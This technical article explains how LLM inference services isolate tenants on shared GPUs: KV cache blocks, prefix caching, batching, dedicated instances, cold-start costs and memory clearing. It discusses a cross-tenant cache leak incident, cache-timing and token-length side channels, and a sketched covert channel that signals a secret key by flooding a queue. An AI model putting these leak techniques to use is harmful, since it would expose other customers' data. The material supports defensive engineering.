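# Compute isolation for AI inference requests on shared hosts

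## What requests share on a model server

Compute isolation for AI inference keeps one customer's requests to an AI model separate from another's when both run on the same machines. Inference means running a trained model on new input. A company that offers a large language model over the internet seldom reserves hardware for each customer, because the hardware is expensive and a single request leaves most of it idle. Instead, it loads the model onto accelerators, usually GPUs (processors with thousands of parallel arithmetic units), and sends every customer's requests to them.

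A *tenant* is a customer or account whose data the service must keep from other customers. A *model instance* is one running copy of a model. It consists of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), held in accelerator memory, and the engine, which is the program that runs requests on them. How much two tenants on one model instance can affect each other depends on what their requests share, and the easiest way to see what they share is to follow one request through the service.

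### The path of a request

A request first reaches a gateway, the web server that accepts calls from outside. Software there splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. A load balancer then picks a model instance. In vLLM, a widely used open-source engine described in Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, the balancer scores each engine by multiplying its number of waiting requests by four and adding the number running, then picks the engine with the lowest score. Other users' traffic therefore affects where a request runs. For example, an engine with 2 requests waiting and 10 running scores 18, so the balancer would instead choose one with none waiting and 15 running, which scores 15.

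The request joins a queue on the chosen engine, which then processes it in two phases. *Prefill* processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. Customers notice prefill mostly as *time to first token*, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first output. *Decode* then produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. The engine turns the token numbers back into text, and the gateway sends the reply whole or as a stream.

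Arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory-reading speed limits decode, so some providers run the two phases on separate servers. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov describe this setup at the network company Cloudflare in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*. The request goes to a prefill server and then to a decode server, with instructions for fetching the intermediate results over the network. One prompt can therefore leave data on both servers and on the link between them.

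### The KV cache and its blocks

Those intermediate results make up the *KV cache*, which is involved in most of the problems that later arise between tenants. A standard transformer language model produces each token by comparing the current position with all earlier ones. For each earlier token, every layer uses a key vector for the comparison and a value vector, which it mixes into the result according to how well the key matched. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they never change, and the engine keeps them instead of recomputing them at every step.

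They take up a lot of room. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. With a factor of 2 for key and value, one token needs

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 131{,}072\ \text{bytes} = 128\ \text{KiB}.$$

A prompt of 1,024 tokens needs 128 MiB of KV cache, although its text would fit in a few kilobytes. The model's weights occupy about 16 GB at the same precision, so the cache for about 122,000 tokens is as large as the model. A single long prompt can need gigabytes. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on request scheduling, reports that one 64K-token request to the model Hy3 takes 10 GB. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* (2026) reports that in production the KV cache usually fills GPU memory before the weights do. To make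 space, the company's decode servers store each number in the cache in 8 bits instead of the default 16, which raised capacity on the model Kimi K2.6 from about 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million.

Engines divide this memory into fixed-size blocks. By default, a vLLM block holds 16 tokens, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks. Each block takes up 2 MiB for Llama-3.1-8B, and a pool of free blocks often contains hundreds of thousands. A request's blocks can be anywhere in the pool, so the engine keeps a block table for each request. *BlockJack* (2026), a paper on attacks against these tables, uses $T_u[i]$ for the entry that gives the number of the physical block behind logical block $i$ of request $u$. For example, the token at position 37, counting from zero, is in logical block 2 at offset 5. If $T_u[2] = 9041$, the engine writes that token's keys and values to physical block 9041 and later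 reads them from there.

A wrong number in that entry points to data from another user's conversation. Memory protection between programs does not prevent this, because all the blocks belong to the same program. The model then uses the other conversation's keys and values as context for its answer, even though a person could not read them.

Cloudflare describes hundreds of requests reading and writing the same physical cache, at volumes where a one-in-a-billion bookkeeping error would occur regularly. Its engineers gave each cache page (or block) a tag that changes whenever the engine reassigns the page. The server checks the tags before supported decode operations and aborts the request if one does not match. In a test with up to eight concurrent requests, this check reduced throughput by less than 1%. It verifies only the mapping between pages and requests, so it cannot detect a page that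 belongs to the right request but still holds an earlier request's data.

### Reusing a shared beginning

Many prompts begin with the same text, because an application puts the same instructions before every question and a chat program resends the whole conversation with every turn. Identical beginnings produce identical keys and values, so an engine can compute them once and reuse them. The store of reusable blocks is called the *prefix cache*.

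To find a match, the engine needs a name for each block that reflects everything up to that point. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* documents the usual solution, a chain of hashes (short fingerprints computed from an input):

$$h_0 = H(s,\ t_0,\dots,t_{B-1}), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1},\ t_{jB},\dots,t_{(j+1)B-1}).$$

Here $B$ is the block size, the $t$ are tokens, and $s$ is an optional *cache salt*, which limits reuse to requests with the same salt. Each hash depends on the one before it, so a different first token changes every hash in the chain. The engine reuses only full blocks. In the documentation's example, each block holds four tokens, and a 14-token prompt shares its first 10 tokens with an earlier prompt. The engine reuses two blocks, or 8 tokens, and computes the other six.

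Prefix caching can greatly shorten the time to first token. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured 149.6 milliseconds for a new prompt and 32.8 milliseconds when the cache already held the first 2,119 tokens. The sender can also see this difference, and cache timing attacks exploit it. vLLM's developers measured a throughput loss below 1% when no prompts matched the cache, and they switched prefix caching on by default. In the workload that *Vesta* examines, 80.6% of requests reuse at least 90% of their prompt. Much of that reuse probably comes from users resending their conversations with each turn, in which case the cached text benefits only the person who wrote it.

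Isolation depends more on what happens when a request ends than on what happens while it runs. vLLM counts the requests using each block. When the count falls to zero, vLLM adds the block to a queue of free blocks but keeps its contents and hash, so it can reuse the block for a new prompt with the same beginning. It deletes the hash only when it needs the space for something else, and even then the old keys and values remain until new ones overwrite them. A customer's blocks may therefore still be in GPU memory five minutes after the customer closes a chat. Data left in memory, on disk or in a cache after its request has finished is called *residual state*.

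Providers describe keeping cached data for anywhere from about five minutes to 24 hours, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), a study of how cached text can be revealed to other customers. The data may also be stored in several places. The Cloudflare system that Chen and colleagues describe shares cached blocks among all the machines in a cluster and copies them to solid-state drives to keep sessions available for longer. To erase one conversation, a provider has to know everywhere its data is stored.

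SGLang, another open-source engine, uses a radix tree instead of hash chains, and prompts with a common beginning share a branch of the tree. Its developers released version 1.0 on 4 December 2026, according to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), so published measurements of 0.5 versions cover earlier releases. Addagada also distinguishes two caches that store finished answers. An exact-response cache returns a stored answer when the whole prompt matches an earlier one byte for byte. A semantic cache does so when the new prompt is close in meaning to an earlier one, by a numerical measure of similarity. If tenants share a semantic cache, one customer can receive an answer that the model wrote for another.

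### Batches, steps and the token budget

To decode one token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory. Reading them for a single request leaves most of the accelerator's arithmetic capacity unused, so the engine computes many requests together as a *batch*. Cloudflare measured 125 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6 with one request and 2,192 with 64. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave as they finish, which is called continuous batching.

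Software also separates the sequences inside a batch. Gordic explains that vLLM joins them end to end into one long "super sequence" and runs the model over it once. Position numbers and attention masks ensure that each token attends only to tokens in its own sequence.

The engine works in *steps*. In each step it selects requests, runs the model once over them, and releases the new tokens. A token budget limits the number of tokens in a step. Sun and Xiao read the code and documentation of ten engines and found step scheduling in all of them. Default budgets include 768 tokens in DeepSpeed-FastGen, 8,192 in TensorRT-LLM and, depending on the GPU's memory, 2,048 to 16,384 in vLLM. Seven of the ten engines can put prefill and decode in the same step, while SGLang, LightLLM and one of LMDeploy's two engines run them in separate steps.

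The token budget makes one request's timing depend on the others. Suppose vLLM has a budget of 2,048 tokens per step and 48 requests in decode. Those requests go first and take one token each, which leaves 2,000. One customer's prompt of 2,500 tokens is at the head of the queue, and another customer's prompt of 400 is behind it. The long prompt takes all 2,000 tokens in this step and needs 500 in the next, so the short prompt has to wait for the next step too. If the first 1,024 tokens of the long prompt were already in the prefix cache, it would need only 1,476 and would finish in the first step, leaving 524 tokens, enough for the short prompt. The second customer would then get a first token one step sooner because an earlier request had put part of the first customer's prompt in the cache. On the L40S GPU that Sun and Xiao used with Llama-3.1-8B, a full step lasts about 156 milliseconds.

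### Shared parts, fixed and changing

The accelerator, its driver and the host machine are below the engine, and the network surrounds them. The table lists what two requests may share at each level when they run on the same model instance, as they ordinarily do.

| Component | What two requests may share | Does it change with user data? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same numbers in accelerator memory | No, read-only while serving |
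| Engine process | Queue, scheduler, block tables, working memory, logs | Yes, with every request |
| KV cache | The pool of blocks, and with a prefix cache also the contents of matching blocks | Yes, with every token |
| Batch | One run of the model and one token budget | Yes, at every step |
| Accelerator | Arithmetic units, memory bandwidth, on-chip caches | Yes: their contents and load follow the work |
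| Driver | The software that assigns accelerator memory and starts work on it | The code does not; its records and queues do |
| Host | Processor, main memory, disks, operating system | Yes: it holds prompts, replies and cache blocks moved off the GPU |
| Network | Gateway, load balancer, links between servers | Yes: sizes and timing of packets follow the text |

Unlike everything else in the table, the weights are not changed by the requests that read them, so they cannot carry anything from one customer to the next. (A provider that trains on its customers' data could put that data into the weights, but it would do so whether or not the customers share a machine.) Requests to mixture-of-experts models also leave the weights unchanged, but each token passes through only some of them. Sun and Xiao point out that the content of the tokens determines the route, so the duration of a step can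 depend on content too.

This is useful to a provider because the weights are the slowest part to load and, for a big model, fill several GPUs by themselves. In principle, a service can share them freely and focus on separating or clearing the parts that change. But there are many such parts, and each can fail in a different way.

### Three boundaries

"Isolated" means little until one knows from what. A service can draw the line around each request, each session or each tenant.

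A boundary around the *request* leaves nothing from one call available to the next, even when the same person sends both. This is the strictest of the three boundaries and wastes the most work. An agent, a model that works through a task in many calls, might make 50 calls and add 2,000 tokens of history each time. The engine would prefill 2.55 million tokens in total if every call started from nothing, but only 100,000 if it kept the session's cache.

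Isolating requests by *session* allows cache reuse within a conversation but not between conversations. On Cloudflare's service, clients can use a request header to mark calls that belong together, and the service steers those calls towards the region that already holds their cache. After the company's heaviest internal users adopted the header, Chen and colleagues saw the share of input tokens served from cache rise from 60% to 80% at peak times. The header is meant to improve speed, but it shows that clients often know which calls belong together, which is the information session isolation would need.

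Commercial services usually draw the boundary at the *tenant*. Providers tell tenants apart by account, as Sun and Xiao stress, but resellers, relays and ordinary applications put many end users behind a single account. Two strangers who use the same homework app may therefore look like one tenant to the model provider. To separate them, the app's developer would have to mark which requests belong to which user.

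### Four ways across

A fault can leak data across any of these boundaries without an attacker. This happened at Cloudflare in 2026 with the model GLM-5.3. *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (Cloudflare, 2026) traces the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. The decode servers read cache pages that still held data from earlier requests, and 155 replies contained other customers' text (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, 2026). The affected requests looked like normal use with very long prompts.

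The weakest deliberate attacker is another customer sending ordinary requests, which anyone with a credit card can do. Addagada defines this attacker as a legitimate user who can send any request and time the first token of each reply to the millisecond, but cannot read kernel or GPU memory, send requests in another tenant's name or observe another tenant's timings.

*A customer running code on the same machine* can do more than one who only sends requests over a network. This happens when a provider rents out part of an accelerator or lets customers run their own programs next to the model. Such code can call the driver directly, allocate memory and read what is in it, or time the hardware far more precisely than a network connection allows. An intruder who is not a customer can gain similar access. In November 2026, someone exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on an inference server of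 the company NEAR AI. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed the user requests that the server processed that day. A shared engine process handles every tenant's text in readable form, so one such flaw exposes the text of all tenants.

Finally, *the operator* is the company that runs the machine, or an employee with administrator rights. The operator controls the software that enforces all the separations described so far, and can switch them off or read the memory they protect. Keeping data from the operator requires hardware support, such as a trusted execution environment, a processor mode that encrypts a workload's memory and isolates it from whoever runs the host. NEAR AI sells a confidential mode built on that technology, and some requests in that mode were among those exposed to the November intruder. Such hardware does little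 against hostile code inside the engine.

Protecting against one of these does not protect against the others. A cache salt stops another user's request from matching your blocks, but it would not have helped with Cloudflare's 155 replies. Wiping every block after use removes leftover data, but two live requests can still compete for the same step.

### Leaks without access

In the fault at Cloudflare, one customer received another's data directly, but leaks are often indirect. A *side channel* is an effect, such as timing or contention, from which an observer can infer data they were not given. *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, by Martinho and Chen, describes one in network traffic. Researchers at Ben Gurion University intercepted encrypted chat replies that arrived token by token. Encryption hid the text but not the size of each packet, which revealed the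 length of each token. A language model trained for the purpose could infer much of the reply from the sequence of lengths. Cloudflare responded by adding a random amount of padding to the tokens.

When two parties who should have no connection deliberately use such an effect to pass data, it becomes a *covert channel*. For example, a program that holds a secret key and may talk only to the model could send one bit per second by flooding the queue with long prompts for a 1 and sending nothing for a 0. An accomplice with another account would send one short request a second and note whether the reply is slow. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes. Researchers measure the rate of covert channels mainly to find out how much data a shared component can carry when both ends cooperate, but an attacker with an unwitting victim will usually get less.

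A server provides *noninterference* if nothing that one tenant observes depends on another tenant's data. The queue with the 400-token prompt violates this, since the second customer's first token came a step earlier when someone else's text was in the cache. Sun and Xiao define the requirement precisely by comparing a world where a victim sends a secret text with one where the victim sends a different text of equal length that nobody else has sent. Everything other tenants then observe, including each token's content and arrival time, the bill and any rejected request, must follow the same probability distribution in both worlds. The definition is demanding, but it compares only texts of equal length and does not restrict the amount of traffic. Even on a service that fully satisfies it, the program with the secret key could still signal to its accomplice by flooding a queue, which works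 with any text.

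## Giving a request its own process, model instance or machine

One way to stop two requests from affecting each other is to have them share less. A provider can reserve anything from a place in a batch to a whole machine for a request, and reserving a larger unit reduces sharing further but costs more. A *dedicated instance* is a model instance reserved for one request, session or tenant. Reserving one for each request can cost many times as much as reserving one for each tenant, so it matters which a provider means.

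### What a provider can reserve

The table runs roughly from the weakest unit to the strongest.

| Reserved unit | No longer shared | Still shared |
|---|---|---|
| Slot in a batch | The request's KV cache blocks while it runs | Engine process, steps and token budget, prefix cache, accelerator, host |
| Process | The memory of that process | Accelerator, driver, host, and the model instance too if the process only handles text |
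| Model instance that takes one request at a time | Batch, engine queue and token budget | Whatever earlier requests left behind, and the accelerator if other processes use it |
| Accelerator partition | A fixed part of the chip's arithmetic units and memory | Power supply, connection to the host, driver, host |
| Whole accelerator | The entire chip and its memory | Driver, host processor, main memory, disks |
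| Whole host | Everything inside the machine | Gateway, load balancer, network, remote storage, operator |

Requests on a shared instance are batched together, and only the engine's own bookkeeping protects them from each other. A separate process adds protection outside the engine, because the operating system gives each process its own address space and the GPU driver does the same for GPU memory. A wrong entry in one engine's block table therefore cannot point to another process's KV cache.

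Some services use a separate process for only part of the work. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a dedicated process that parses each request's network data before it reaches inference software shared between requests. Google Cloud's *Closing the efficiency gap in LLM serving with model co-hosting* describes running several complete vLLM engines on one machine, each in its own process with a fixed share of GPU memory. When two small models each had 40% of the memory, one of them, Gemma-3n, handled 30.21 requests per second, compared with 30.96 when it ran alone. Google's aim was to save hardware, and the small loss of throughput is weak evidence on whether timing could leak information between the processes.

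Limiting an instance to one request at a time prevents requests from sharing a batch, but data from one request may still be present when the next one runs. A hardware partition keeps other programs off part of the chip, but the engine inside it may still batch requests from hundreds of customers. To rule out both problems, a provider has to run one request at a time in a partition or on a whole accelerator, then discard or clean the instance before the next one.

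*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) compares NVIDIA's mechanisms for dividing a GPU. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) creates hardware partitions with their own arithmetic units and memory. Green Contexts reserve some of the arithmetic units for a process but do not isolate the memory system.

The largest models don't fit in the smaller units. GLM-5.2, an open model that Cloudflare serves, has 705 GB of weights at 8 bits per number. Cloudflare spreads them over eight GPUs, at about 88 GB each, so one instance takes up all eight. For small models, giving each tenant its own GPU in a shared host can be practical. Google Cloud ran eight vLLM engines on a host with eight GPUs and measured about 7.8 times the throughput of one GPU, so the engines hardly slowed each other down.

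### The life of a per-request instance

A service can create a new model instance for every request and end it afterwards. At *admission*, the gateway checks the caller's account and decides whether to start an instance, queue the request or reject it. Alibaba Cloud's *Instance isolation overview* describes such a mode for Function Compute, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. By default, Function Compute reuses instances, and one instance may process several requests at once. If the customer turns on request isolation, the platform limits each instance to one request at a time and releases the instance as soon as the request ends. With session isolation, an instance accepts requests from only one session, until that session expires. Alibaba suggests instance isolation for environments where AI agents run code and for text-to-image generation, among other uses.

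A concurrency limit of one is easy to enforce because the engine needs no changes. However, a second request that arrives while the first is running has to wait or get another instance, so running a burst of 50 requests at the same time takes 50 instances.

In the next step, *placement*, a scheduler looks for a machine with a free accelerator, preferably one that can get the model's weights quickly. *How we achieved truly serverless GPUs* (Frye, Belotti and Bubna, 2026), which describes the cloud platform Modal, reports that renting a new machine from a cloud provider and checking its health takes minutes to tens of minutes. Modal avoids this wait by keeping a buffer of idle GPUs that many applications share. An instance created for one request may therefore run on a GPU that another customer's program was using a minute earlier.

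The new process then needs the *weights*, which it usually copies from storage. NVIDIA timed this for the 15 GB of Llama 3 8B, using a program that reads many parts of the file at once. Copying took 4.88 seconds from Amazon's S3 object storage, and 7.53 and 14.34 seconds from two types of solid-state drive.

Mapping the weights into each new process is potentially much faster than copying them. A single service keeps the weights in GPU memory, and each process maps that memory into its own address space. NVIDIA has developed a GPU Memory Service that lets weights stay in memory after the process using them ends. In principle, a provider could use such a service to end the process after every request and leave the weights in place. The mapping would have to be read-only, since a process that could change the weights could affect the answers to every later request.

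Before the instance can run the request, its engine has to prepare the GPU and compile the model, which often takes longer than loading the weights. Prefill and decode then run as usual, with a batch size of one. The instance has to keep running until it has sent the last token to the gateway. Shutting it down doesn't delete copies of the prompt or reply in the gateway's memory or in logs.

At *teardown*, the provider can end the process, keep it for the next request or put it to sleep. Ending the process releases its memory but does not guarantee that the memory is cleared. vLLM (2025) offers a sleep mode, which keeps the process alive and either moves the weights to the host's main memory or discards them. Waking is 18 to 200 times faster than a full reload. However, the next request runs in the same process, which may still hold data stored outside the memory that sleep mode empties.

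Fast switching can also make the lives of two instances overlap. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *InstantInfer*, describe a system that starts the next model's process while the old one is still serving. The new process can load libraries and set up communication without GPU memory, so it only has to wait when it is ready to use that memory. If the new process starts at time $T$ and needs $t_1$ seconds to get ready, and the old one needs $t_2$ seconds to release its GPU memory, the system shuts down the old one at

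$$\max(T + t_1 - t_2,\ T).$$

For example, if $t_1$ is 26 seconds and $t_2$ is 4, the old instance keeps serving for 22 seconds after the new one starts. This schedule and faster loading together made the interruption 4.6 to 11.8 times shorter than with ordinary vLLM or SGLang. The two processes do not use the same GPU memory at the same time, but they run on the same host. A service that removes one tenant's instance before starting the next tenant's would lose the time saved by this overlap.

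### How long a fresh start takes

Starting an instance when none is ready is called a *cold start*. Yuan and colleagues measured cold starts of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. Once a model was ready, it produced the first token for a 1,000-token prompt in 0.08 to 0.81 seconds.

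Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed the stages of a cold start. Qwen2.5-7B took 74.3 seconds to start on a server that had never run it. Compiling the model into GPU code took 24.4 seconds, and setting up the engine took 17.2. The engine spent another 12.6 seconds on trial runs to find how much memory it could give the KV cache. Starting the first process took 7.5 seconds, and loading the weights took only 6.9. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, loading the weights took 5% to 11% of the startup time.

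Loading weights can take up most of the startup time for a larger model. Yuan and colleagues report that vLLM needed 236 seconds to start Qwen3-235B-A22B and spent 162 of them, or 69%, loading weights. They had saved the compiled code beforehand, which removed much of the work that takes the most time in the other measurements, and the model is more than ten times the size of any that Kim and colleagues tested. Faster storage therefore helps mainly with large models, while small ones benefit more from doing the setup in advance.

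A *warm pool* contains processes that have done part of the setup before a request arrives. Kim and colleagues' warm containers have loaded the software libraries and connected to the GPU, but have not loaded a model. An idle container, together with the template process described below, uses 2.9 GB of main memory, 264 MiB of GPU memory and 2.5% of one processor core, so a provider can keep one ready for every GPU. Each container serves one deployment of a model and then exits, because its engine retains state from that model. A deployment may answer several requests, but the same design would suit a service that gives each request a new process.

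A provider that uses each container only once must replace it quickly. Building a replacement from scratch took 13.9 seconds, so in a one-hour test with 403 requests, no warm container was ready for 28% of cold starts. The system therefore copies a template process that has loaded the libraries but never used the GPU. Making a replacement this way took 7.6 seconds, and a container was then ready for every cold start in the test. Neither the template nor an unused container has handled any customer's data, so a new process cannot inherit any from them.

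Kim and colleagues also let all servers read the weights and compiled code from one shared memory pool, which they emulated with two virtual machines on one host. The first server to run a model writes these files, which cannot be changed afterwards. Together with the warm containers, the pool cut cold starts from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. The pool contains no prompts, but it makes every server depend on code that another one produced, so a compromised server could pass altered code to the others.

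A *snapshot* saves the whole initialised process. NVIDIA's Dynamo Snapshot first has the GPU driver copy GPU memory into main memory. A Linux tool called CRIU then writes the process's memory, threads and open files to disk. To restore the process, the system reverses these steps, possibly on another machine, and the process resumes at the instruction where it stopped.

Every instance restored from a snapshot starts with whatever the process had in memory when the snapshot was taken, so the timing matters for isolation. NVIDIA takes the snapshot after the engine has finished its setup but before the instance can receive requests. The KV cache is still empty at that point, so the system leaves it out, which reduces the snapshot for the small model Qwen3-0.6B from about 190 GiB to 6 GiB. A snapshot of an instance that had already served customers could copy their text into every instance restored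 from it.

For gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, NVIDIA also removed the weights from the snapshot and loaded them in parallel from eight solid-state drives. This cut the start time 21-fold, to under 5 seconds. It was a proof of concept. The experimental release in May 2026 did not load weights separately and supported only single-GPU models. NVIDIA's documentation lists about 10 seconds for an ordinary restore and about a minute for a cold start.

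| Measured by | Model and engine | Ordinary start | Faster start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, vLLM | 74.3 s | 16.0 s, warm container and shared pool |
| Frye and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, vLLM | 95.7 s | 13.8 s, snapshot |
| Frye and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, SGLang | 83.7 s | 17.5 s, snapshot |
| NVIDIA | gpt-oss-120b | 21 times as long | Under 5 s, snapshot with separate weights |

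The Modal figures are averages over more than ten thousand cold starts in regular use, and they include the wait for a machine. Modal restored about 15 million instances from GPU snapshots between February and April 2026. Like NVIDIA's release, its snapshots work only with single-GPU programs, because processes that communicate across GPUs often deadlock when one of them pauses.

Some reported results are much better. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that the FlashServe system produced the first token within a second for 95% of requests in a replay of real cloud traffic. Many of those requests presumably went to an instance that was already running, which cannot happen in a service that starts a new one for every request.

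Even an 11-second start is more than ten times as long as the usual wait for a first token. A provider could hide this delay from customers by keeping fully loaded spare instances, giving each request one and discarding it afterwards, but each start would still take up GPU time. If a reply takes 10 seconds and preparing the next instance takes 16, the GPU generates text for 10 of every 26 seconds, or 38% of the time. With an ordinary start of 74.3 seconds, the share falls to 12%.

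### Why serving one request at a time is expensive

Giving one request a dedicated instance adds start-up overhead and prevents batching with other requests. For large models, the loss of batching can add far more overhead than start-up does.

With a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token), a decode step reads the weights once for the whole batch and each request's KV cache separately. Let $W$ be the size of the weights, $K$ the size of one request's KV cache, $M$ the memory bandwidth and $b$ the number of requests in the batch. As long as memory reads are the bottleneck, the time for a step and the total output per second are

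$$t(b) = \frac{W + bK}{M}, \qquad R(b) = \frac{b}{t(b)} = \frac{bM}{W + bK}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $W$ is about 16 GB, and a conversation of 2,000 tokens has a KV cache of about 0.26 GB. Serving one such request alone therefore requires reading 16.26 GB per token. With 64 such requests in a batch, each step reads 32.8 GB and produces 64 tokens, or 0.51 GB per token. Batching thus raises output about 32-fold. The gain is less than 64-fold because the requests share the weights, but each has its own KV cache that must be read.

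The first two columns below show measurements Cloudflare published in August 2026 for the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2. The other two columns are derived from the first two.

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each request | Output relative to one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 8 | 425 | 53 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 683 | 43 | 11.4 |
| 32 | 994 | 31 | 16.6 |
| 64 | 1,672 | 26 | 27.9 |

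Serving requests one at a time instead of in a batch of 64 reduces the output of the same eight GPUs by a factor of 28. A customer with a dedicated instance gets 1,000 tokens in about 17 seconds instead of 38, but the reply uses 133 GPU-seconds instead of 4.8. At two such replies per second, a service would need about 33 one-request instances, or 267 GPUs. Two shared instances with a total of 16 GPUs could handle the same traffic. These figures exclude the time to start the instances.

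GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each step has to read more of the weights as the batch grows, which makes batching somewhat less effective than for a dense model. Compressing the weights also reduces the benefit of batching. With 4-bit weights, Cloudflare measured 92 tokens per second for one request and 1,933 for 64, a factor of 21.

The factor of 28 applies only if the shared instance would otherwise have been full. When only eight requests are running at a time, processing them one by one reduces output by a factor of 7. A dedicated instance for a tenant that always has eight requests running would produce about a quarter of the output of a full shared one. The cost of isolation per token therefore depends heavily on how much traffic falls within the boundary, and is much lower for large customers than for small ones.

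### Where the cost is lower

Serving requests one at a time wastes GPU capacity mainly during decode, because one long prompt can already keep the arithmetic units busy during prefill. Cloudflare's GLM-5.2 servers process about 10,160 prompt tokens per second with 8-bit weights. Suppose that a single prompt runs at that speed and that the same GPUs handle both phases. A request to classify a 10,000-token document and give a 60-token answer then takes about one second for prefill and one for decode when it runs alone. In a batch of 64, its share of the decode time would be only 0.04 seconds. Isolation therefore roughly doubles the request's total GPU time, even though it multiplies the decode portion by 28. This makes requests with long documents and short answers good candidates for per-request instances.

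Giving each request its own instance is also practical for small models. Martín and colleagues note that inference with small batches usually leaves much of a GPU unused, so a provider can run several one-request instances on it. Each instance needs its own copy of the weights unless the processes share one, but a model with 1 billion parameters takes only about 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The instances still compete for memory bandwidth, and without partitions they can affect each other's speed.

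In offline work, nobody is waiting for the first token, so a slow start is easier to accept. One customer may also send enough work to fill a batch. Frye and colleagues describe Reducto, a company that extracts data from documents. A customer may suddenly ask it to process an entire company's files within tens of minutes, on hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Snapshots shortened Reducto's cold starts from about 70 seconds to 12. For a ten-minute job, that reduces start-up from about 10% of the time to 2%. If each instance serves only one customer during the job, documents from different customers are never batched together, and batches can still be full. This isolates jobs from each other, but documents within a job still share everything.

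These are exceptions, and some engineers consider separate instances unnecessary. *Securing the Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search company documents, argues that tenants can safely share a model as long as the system puts only authorised documents into each prompt. With $N$ tenants and $M$ models, a shared service needs about $M$ deployments instead of $N \times M$. The paper calls per-tenant instances costly and impractical at scale, which is right for tenants with little traffic. However, its security argument covers which documents enter a prompt and assumes that the engine keeps prompts apart afterwards. In the GLM-5.3 fault at Cloudflare, the engine would have mixed up the prompts even if each had contained only authorised text.

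### What "dedicated" means in commercial services

Most commercial offers reserve capacity or hardware for a customer, whose own users still share it. Microsoft's *Provisioned throughput* describes units of processing capacity that the company holds for one deployment, whether or not any requests arrive. The customer pays by the hour for a guaranteed rate of tokens, and the rate per unit depends on the model. Some plans keep processing in one region, while others route it around the world. The reserved capacity protects the customer from slowdowns when other customers are busy, but a guaranteed token rate does not by itself mean that the GPUs serve no one else.

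Microsoft offers an option called spillover, which sends requests to a standard deployment when a customer's provisioned capacity is full. Standard deployments share capacity among customers, so a customer who chose provisioned capacity for isolation would need to leave spillover off and accept rejected requests at busy times.

A *dedicated endpoint* reserves hardware for one customer. Together AI promises "single-tenant, isolated GPUs" with its *Dedicated Model Inference* and charges for each minute the hardware runs, regardless of how many requests it receives. Fireworks AI likewise reserves GPUs for an account and charges for idle ones. Such an endpoint keeps other companies' requests out of the batch, the KV cache and the accelerator. It still batches that customer's requests together, because the hardware would otherwise lose most of its throughput.

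The "tenant" in these offers is again the account that pays. Modular, which sells a similar product, describes a private endpoint for an organisation and a pool of capacity for its users. If a homework app rents a dedicated endpoint, its pupils share the GPUs only with each other, but requests from any two pupils may be in the same batch.

An application's users may also share a prefix cache on dedicated hardware. According to Fireworks AI's *Prompt caching*, a dedicated deployment by default uses one cache for all its requests, even if the customer's application serves many tenants. The company acknowledges a minor risk that an attacker could use response times to learn whether a particular prompt is in the cache. On its shared service, each account has a separate cache. Moving to dedicated hardware therefore doesn't separate an application's users from each other's cached text. To do that,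 the developer has to attach a different isolation key to each user's requests, and the users still share batches and the engine process.

Together AI's dedicated service also uses a small model that continuously learns from live traffic. It speeds up decoding by predicting several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks. The check protects the quality of the answers, but decoding is faster when the predictions are right. If the small model learns from all of an endpoint's users together, one user's text could slightly affect the speed of another's replies.

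To give each user a separate instance, an application has to create one per user and pay for it even while the user reads or types. Alibaba's session isolation comes closer to providing one instance per user than the dedicated endpoints do, and it bills idle time at a fifth to an eighth of the normal GPU price, depending on the card. The GPU for a 30-minute session with 5 minutes of computation costs the same as 8 to 10 minutes of full use. The model must fit on the hardware available to one instance, and the session's requests still can't be batched with those of other users.

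## Clearing memory between requests, and what happens when it fails

A service that shares model instances between customers has to prevent each request from reading data left by the previous one. Inference engines usually leave that data in the cache until a later request overwrites it, rather than erasing it.

### Why engines overwrite instead of erasing

Cornelißen gives performance as the usual reason for not erasing memory blocks between requests. Erasing a block means writing zeros to it shortly before writing real data. The prefix cache is another reason to leave blocks alone, since it can only save work if their contents stay in memory after the request ends.

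Leftover data is harmless as long as nobody reads it. With 16-token blocks, the second block of a 17-token prompt holds one new token followed by 15 positions of old data. The engine tracks the prompt's length and ignores those positions.

Let $L_u$ be the current length of request $u$, $B$ the block size and $T_u$ its block table. For every position $i < L_u$, the last write to offset $i \bmod B$ of physical block $T_u[\lfloor i/B \rfloor]$ must have come from $u$, or from a request whose cache $u$ may reuse. This condition fails if an entry in $T_u$ is wrong, because the engine then reads another request's block. It also fails if $L_u$ counts unfilled positions, or if a delayed write from another request arrives after $u$'s own.

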